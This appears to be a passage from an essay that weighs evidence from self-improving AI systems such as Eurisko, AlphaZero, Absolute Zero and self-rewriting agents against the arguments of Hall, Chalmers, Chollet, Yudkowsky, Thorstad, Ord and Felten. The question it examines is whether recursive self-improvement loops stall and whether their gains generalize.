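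Skill often carried over from one board size to another. Networks trained on a small board sometimes won every game on a large board against networks trained on that large board. Part of their advantage was that games on a small board are shorter, so they could complete more training in the same 20 hours.

The networks copied from one game to another mostly won close to 0% of their games. The main exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a smaller version of shogi, which won 97% of its games at full-sized shogi. Some networks trained on games about making lines won over 30% at Connect6, another game of that kind.

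Soemers and colleagues then gave the copied networks another 20 hours of training on the new game. Earlier practice often helped in games about making lines. But many networks that had first learned Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, were still much worse at ordinary Hex than networks that had never played the diagonal version.

These experiments used far less computation than AlphaZero, so they don't rule out broader skills in larger networks. They do show that a method that works on many games can produce skill that works on only a few.

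Methods spread much further, usually because people adapted them. Eurisko's approach worked in a simulation of evolution, where the program identified changes that tended to help animals when they occurred together and made those combinations more likely. A single generation might then bring thicker fur, whiter fur and smaller ears. Lenat reports rapid progress with such heuristics and almost none with random mutations. But these heuristics were about animals, and the program hadn't learned them from designing fleets.

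Lenat needed expert help with chips. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, which he wrote with Sutherland and Gibbons, describes a loop that generates and tests devices, much as Eurisko had generated and tested fleets. The program quickly rediscovered the silicon diode and a common type of transistor, mainly because both had short descriptions in the language people had given it. Gibbons then had it work at a higher level, where it found its more useful designs.

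AlphaZero's method also spread through people. *Learning to Play* lists several programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela, whose developers reimplemented it. In all these cases, people recognized that the procedure might work elsewhere and transferred it themselves.

Hyperagents are a partial exception, because the loop improved part of its own method, and the improvements carried over, without anyone rewriting them, to grading proofs. People still chose the new task and how to score it.

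Before pretrained language models, the clearest examples of a skill spreading were the XLand agents, which could play games they hadn't trained on, and the learned optimizers, which could train networks larger than the ones used in their own training. Both had trained on a wide range of tasks.

### The loop or the starting point

AlphaZero started from random weights, while Absolute Zero started from a pretrained language model. The two systems also used different loops, so either difference could explain why Absolute Zero's gains spread further.

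The gains depended on the starting model. Zhao and colleagues ran the same loop on Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and their combined scores in coding and mathematics rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. In mathematics, the 7-billion-weight Coder model began behind the general model of the same size but finished slightly ahead.

The 14B Coder model began with a lower mathematics score than the 7B one, which suggests that the first test missed some of what the larger model could do. Some of its large gain may therefore come from eliciting ability it already had, though larger models may also learn more from each problem.

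*SE-Bench* (2026) also found a limit to what this kind of loop can add. It tested whether models could absorb new knowledge from software documentation by setting themselves exercises. Self-play in the style of Absolute Zero failed, but training the model to imitate worked answers to similar exercises succeeded. The model could therefore write useful training material for itself, but reinforcement learning was a poor way to learn new facts from it. The result covers only one kind of knowledge and one benchmark, so it doesn't show that such loops can never teach a model to reason better.

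To separate the loop from the starting point, one needs a loop that starts with no knowledge and still produces broad transfer. Cowsik and colleagues came close. They started two small networks from random weights, and each round worked like this:

1. The generator wrote programs in the tiny language.
2. A computer ran them, producing sequences of bytes, the units in which computers store text, images and sound.
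3. The learner trained to predict each next byte.
4. The generator earned a reward for sequences that would push the learner's weights further along the line of its recent learning, in either direction.

They had first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict, but a program can produce these by inserting random bytes, from which the learner learns nothing.

The learner never trained on natural data, yet it got better at predicting text, images, speech and music. Its loss L followed the formula

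L = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation and E is a floor that more computation can't get below. Each doubling of C reduced the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. A control that drew random programs from the same language improved much more slowly. The learner could also work out how to reverse a string from examples in its input, without any change to its weights, and the control showed little sign of this ability.

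Since neither network began with any knowledge of language or images, elicitation can't explain these results. Cowsik and colleagues also trained new learners on programs collected from the generator, and these learners did better on natural data when the programs came from later in the generator's training. The loop had therefore become better at teaching, as well as improving its original learner.

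But predicting bytes slightly better is far from solving mathematics problems. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, and the researchers used text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the networks. A hand-designed grammar produced better training data than self-play for text and code, though worse data for images and sound. Even an ideal version of this loop couldn't learn facts about the world, such as who won a particular election, because nothing in the loop contains them.

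Learning to choose better training material made a large difference here but a fairly small one in Absolute Zero. A likely reason is that a pretrained model can already write reasonable problems, while a randomly initialized network has to discover what a useful problem looks like. But the two experiments measured different abilities. Also, in Absolute Zero the same weights set and solved the problems, so the problem-setter kept changing even without its own reward.

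A better experiment would start with copies of one model saved at several stages of pretraining. One copy from each stage would go through the self-improvement loop, while another would train with the same amount of computation on problems from a fixed problem-setter. Both would then take tests in subjects outside the loop, with good prompts and many attempts at each problem, to check whether any gains came from drawing out abilities the model already had.

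Suppose a fully pretrained model goes from 40 to 50 points with the loop and from 40 to 48 with the fixed problem-setter. The changing problems then account for only 2 of the 10 points gained. If that advantage stayed at about 2 points for copies with less pretraining, it would come mainly from the loop. If it disappeared, the loop would depend on knowledge the model already had. Copies from very early in pretraining couldn't read a mathematics question, so they would need simpler tests, such as the byte predictions that Cowsik and colleagues used.

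## What the cases show about the singularity argument

Critics of Good's argument conclude from loops like these that self-improvement always stops eventually, and that a system can get much better at one thing while its other abilities stay the same.

### The bootstrap fallacy

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) reports that many AI researchers and cognitive scientists dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself endlessly as the "bootstrap fallacy". Half a century of attempts had produced only systems that eventually stopped improving. People most often cited AM and Eurisko as examples, which Hall finds ironic because those two came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted.

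Hall agrees that many machines stall, but he doesn't accept that every possible machine must. There may be a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a learner can improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. If such a level exists, the failures of systems below it are weak evidence about systems above it.

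Hall has two main reasons to think self-improvement can continue. The first is evolution, which builds new structures out of old ones, as AM did with concepts. Each new structure adds to the number of possible changes. The reasoning that explains AM's decline would also imply that evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. The second reason, to which Hall gives more weight, is science. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and become less open to new ideas, but the scientific community keeps learning. Hall argues that if a machine can match one scientist, a group of such machines can match the community.

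These examples show that a search can go on for a very long time, but not that it can go on forever. Defenders of the threshold view can also explain away any stalled loop by saying it was below the threshold. Hall partly avoids this problem by placing the threshold for unlimited feedback roughly at a community of AI systems, each about as capable as a research scientist. People could check whether such a community exists before seeing whether the loop stalls.

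Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, had argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, among other things, that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, so intelligence can't give an AI that kind of power. Yudkowsky replied that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, yet humans have walked on the Moon.

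### What a stalled loop is evidence for

Suppose someone considers three hypotheses equally likely before hearing about Eurisko. To update using Bayes's rule, they multiply each hypothesis's probability by the chance of what happened if that hypothesis were true, then scale the results to add up to 100%. The 10% in the table is only an assumption for the example.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance that Eurisko stalls | Probability after |
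|---|---|---|---|
| Every loop stalls | 33.3% | 100% | 47.6% |
| Only loops below a threshold stall, and Eurisko was below it | 33.3% | 100% | 47.6% |
| Most loops keep going, whatever their starting ability | 33.3% | 10% | 4.8% |

Eurisko's failure makes it more likely that every self-improvement loop stalls, but only because it makes it less likely that most loops keep going. It doesn't help decide between the view that every loop stalls and the threshold view, because Eurisko was certain to fail if either was true. For the same reason, failures by ten more programs of Eurisko's ability wouldn't help decide between them.

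A stall is evidence against the threshold view only if, on that view, the loop had some chance of continuing. Suppose that, if there is a threshold, a recent coding agent has a 30% chance of being above it. The chance of a stall on the threshold view is then 70%. If that view and the view that every loop stalls start at even odds, one stall raises the probability of the second to 1/(1 + 0.7), or 59%. Five independent stalls would raise it to 86%. But if all five agents use similar language models, they are probably all on the same side of the threshold, and the last four stalls add little evidence.

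The most useful case so far is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which improved with GPT-4 and got worse with GPT-3.5. A threshold would produce this result, although GPT-4's loop might also have stalled if it had run longer. A better test would be to give increasingly strong models the same simple scaffolding and measure k for each. If k rose toward 1 as the models improved, as it did in Fermi's reactor when his team pulled out the rod, that would favor the threshold view. If k stayed about the same, something other than the model's ability would probably be the limit.

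The agents now doing research at AI companies come closest to Hall's threshold. Google's steady index of progress doesn't yet count against the threshold view, because people still guided or contributed to most of the code changes. The view would be hard to defend if AI systems did nearly all the work of building their successors and the gains still died out.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

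Thorstad expects a slowdown for a reason that doesn't depend on failed programs. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch, even for a better angler. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so companies needed far more people and money to keep up that pace.

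Even a slight decline in the gain from each round matters over many rounds. If a loop's first gain is 10% and each later gain is 95% of the one before, the system never gets beyond about seven times its starting level, while a system that gains 10% every round grows without limit. After ten rounds, though, the first system would be at 2.2 times its starting level and the second at 2.6 times, a difference that noisy tests could easily hide.

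Early acceleration can mislead people too. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model of world population that fitted the rapid growth of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth later slowed. The learned optimizers that trained each other sped up for part of a ten-day run, which is not enough to rule out a similar slowdown. Ord argues mathematically that, without strong assumptions about how returns change, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

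Diminishing returns don't settle the matter, because a loop may also supply more researchers. Ord describes a model in which the efficiency of AI systems, A, improves at a rate proportional to

L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers, λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling the systems' efficiency doubles the number that can run at once. L then grows in proportion to A, and the rate becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β.

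With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, doubling A makes improvement about 2.5 times as fast (2^1.3). With β = 1, the factor is only 1.7, which is too little to sustain even exponential growth. So the loop may still accelerate even if Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find. None of the eight cases provides a measurement of λ or β.

Ord points out that this model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, since it adds workers without making any of them more capable. Chalmers thinks that greater speed and numbers might be nearly enough. He imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Hall separates speed from ability, arguing that a faster computer can't ultimately work out anything that a slower one couldn't. Hall's distinction is more useful for judging whether gains spread, because even a thousand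 copies of a chess program can't do algebra.

### Bottlenecks and new methods

Chollet expects other parts of a system to hold back any part that improves itself. Better robots can build better robots, larger empires can conquer more territory, and richer investors can make more money, but none of these processes has led to explosive growth. He considers science perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and he says its progress has been linear.

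Hall used science to argue the opposite, describing its progress as exponential. They can disagree so completely because scientific progress has no standard unit. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has advanced at a steady rate in recent decades but attributes this to human bureaucracy. He answers the more general claim, that no complex system in the real world keeps compounding, with a graph of world economic output. He says the economy would have "run out of wheat in 1200 CE" if people had not repeatedly found ways around bottlenecks.

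Yudkowsky is right that economic growth refutes the general claim, but compounding can be very slow. Thorstad notes that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

McDermott raised a related objection to Chalmers, that no method of improvement works indefinitely. Chalmers replied in 2012 that he didn't expect a single method to be enough, because more intelligent systems would keep finding new ones. Self-play at Go and search over a fixed set of network designs both leveled off, which fits this view. The test is whether the improved system then found the next method, and in these cases people nearly always found it instead. Hyperagents invented some useful tools for themselves but still leveled off.

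### Chess ratings

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question Good's argument in a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Over more than 30 years, the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line, even though computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten considers what would happen if the rate of improvement in machine design similarly depended only on the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow like T log(T), where T is time. It would rise about twentyfold between T = 10 and T = 100, compared with tenfold under linear growth.

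Felten says machine design might work this way, but we can't know whether it does. He concludes that Good was wrong to call an intelligence explosion unquestionable. Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling. He invites anyone who disagrees to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

Ord gives the example of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which rise exponentially when Elo ratings rise linearly. Other measures have the same ambiguity. Suppose a system's success rate on a task goes from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The gains are 9 and 0.9 percentage points, so k, the ratio of each gain to the previous one, is 0.1. But the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Those gains are 90 and 900, so k is 10.

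Another weakness in Felten's argument is that chess programs don't design anything. His graph shows how playing strength changed with the hardware and ideas that people supplied. The family trees of self-rewriting agents are much better evidence on the proportionality thesis than 30 years of chess ratings.

### Whether one ability can grow alone

Chollet's essay also gives a reason to expect gains to stay narrow. He argues that general intelligence doesn't exist, because every intelligent system we know is specialized. An octopus's intelligence, for example, is suited to the life of an octopus. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

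Yudkowsky answers with an example about predicting coin flips. One program always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives 151/227, or about 67%. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than the program that always predicts 73%. Averaged over every possible sequence of flips, neither does better than chance. But most possible sequences have no pattern, while the real world has many. So the theorem doesn't rule out one system being much more general than another.

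The example also shows how an ability can improve without broadening. If heads and tails alternate perfectly, a person soon notices, but Laplace's rule only gets closer to predicting 50%. More flips won't help, because the rule cannot represent alternation. One can prove from such a system's structure, though not from any finite record of its results, that the correlation premise fails. AlphaZero's chess network is similar, since none of its outputs is a Go move. A language model can at least write down the answer to any question, so this proof doesn't apply to it.

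Hall discusses a broader version of this problem. Every learner has to assume something about what it will find, and stronger assumptions make learning faster but narrower, so a useful learner may have to be limited. His answer is that a community of learners can try many different assumptions and keep the ones that work. This fits XLand and AdA only loosely, because their breadth came from varied tasks, while Hall's argument relies on varied learners.

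The correlation premise doesn't require one ability that improves everything. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a common argument about powerful AI requires only systems that are highly capable at various useful tasks, not a unified general intelligence. One can ask separately whether a gain in programming spreads to mathematics, persuasion or biology, and the answers may differ.

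Ord suggests that performance may level off in fields where nothing can provide a reliable score, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. The cases hardly test this, because when practice on code or simple games improved a language model, the improvement was on tests with definite answers, mostly in mathematics.

Some of the commentators Chalmers answered in 2012 thought that AI would lack something other than raw intelligence, such as understanding. He replied that the argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. The logic does still hold, but each new quantity needs its own evidence that it amplifies itself, and experiments on coding agents provide evidence only about programming.

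### Creating an ability without having it

Chalmers has another answer for critics who find that G grows without H. He argues that it is enough for H′, the ability to create systems that have H, to grow with G. In his example, a better designer may be no happier but may well be better at designing happy systems. Those systems could be offshoots that play no part in designing the next generation, provided that the designers choose to build them. Chalmers still considers it an open question how closely such abilities are correlated.

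If H′ is what matters, some cases become much less relevant. AlphaZero creates no other systems, so its inability to do anything but play its game is almost no evidence about H′. A learned optimizer can train one network to recognize photos and another to predict words, even though it can do neither itself. VeLO's improvement in training therefore helped it create many kinds of system, at least below the size where it became unreliable. The improved code that AlphaEvolve finds for training Gemini may similarly help with everything the next Gemini learns.

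Hyperagents provide the most direct test, since practice on other tasks helped them produce programs that graded mathematical proofs. Much of that gain came from fixing the answer format, so this is some evidence that H′ can spread, but not that it grows very far.

H′ is also harder to observe than H, because the ability to create something shows up only when someone asks for it. People chose every new task in these experiments and decided how to score the results, so a loop could be gaining the ability to produce excellent medical software without anyone having checked. That makes it harder to conclude that the gains stayed narrow, but an untested ability isn't evidence that they spread.

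### Proportionality and correlation in the record

The evidence on whether G′ keeps up with G comes from systems that make their own successors. The weak correlations in the family trees of self-rewriting agents and VeLO's failure to train another VeLO count against the proportionality thesis.

These cases are weaker evidence against what Chalmers's argument needs. He says the thesis needs to hold for only one class of systems, and only for the number of rounds it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. A critic of this version has to show that every promising class fails before reaching superintelligence, and a defender should name a class that works. Nobody has demonstrated such a class.

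The best evidence on whether H rises with G comes mostly from other experiments, which show that gains spread in some cases but not in others. Progress at hide-and-seek didn't make agents better at building. Practice on code made language models better at mathematics, even if much of that improvement came from eliciting ability they already had.

No case tests both premises well, because nobody has yet observed a large, self-sustaining gain in a system whose other abilities could also be tested. AlphaZero's skill rose from random play to far above human level, but its network could not be tested for any other ability. Absolute Zero's models could attempt almost any written task, but their coding scores rose by only three to five points.

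### Which loops people call narrow

The claim that narrow loops don't generalize is true by definition if people call a loop narrow only after its gains fail to spread. Absolute Zero, for example, trained only on short Python problems. People describe it as a way to train general reasoning because its mathematics scores rose, but if they hadn't, it would now look like another narrow loop.

People also tend not to class a system as a narrow loop if its gains spread. When AI agents help build a better language model, people usually count the result as progress in general AI and rarely compare it with Eurisko. Evolution rarely appears on lists of narrow loops either, although Chalmers notes that it might count as an indirect kind of self-improving system. Natural selection favors only reproductive success, which is about as narrow as a criterion can be, yet it produced animals that can do mathematics.

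Hall says that some early AI programs learned from experience, but only within an area their designers had defined, while others were general only because people had programmed them to be. Almost all the self-improving programs of that period were narrow, which is as much evidence about the methods of the time as about self-improvement.

Published results may also be biased the other way, toward showing transfer. Researchers who find that a skill transfers have a clear reason to report it, while those who find nothing may leave the test out.

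One remedy is to classify loops by what their evaluators scored, before looking at any other results. Eurisko's fleet battles, AlphaZero's chess, OpenAI's hide-and-seek, SPIRAL's three simple games and Absolute Zero's code problems would then all count as narrow. The gains clearly spread to other subjects in SPIRAL and Absolute Zero, the only two of the five that started from pretrained language models.
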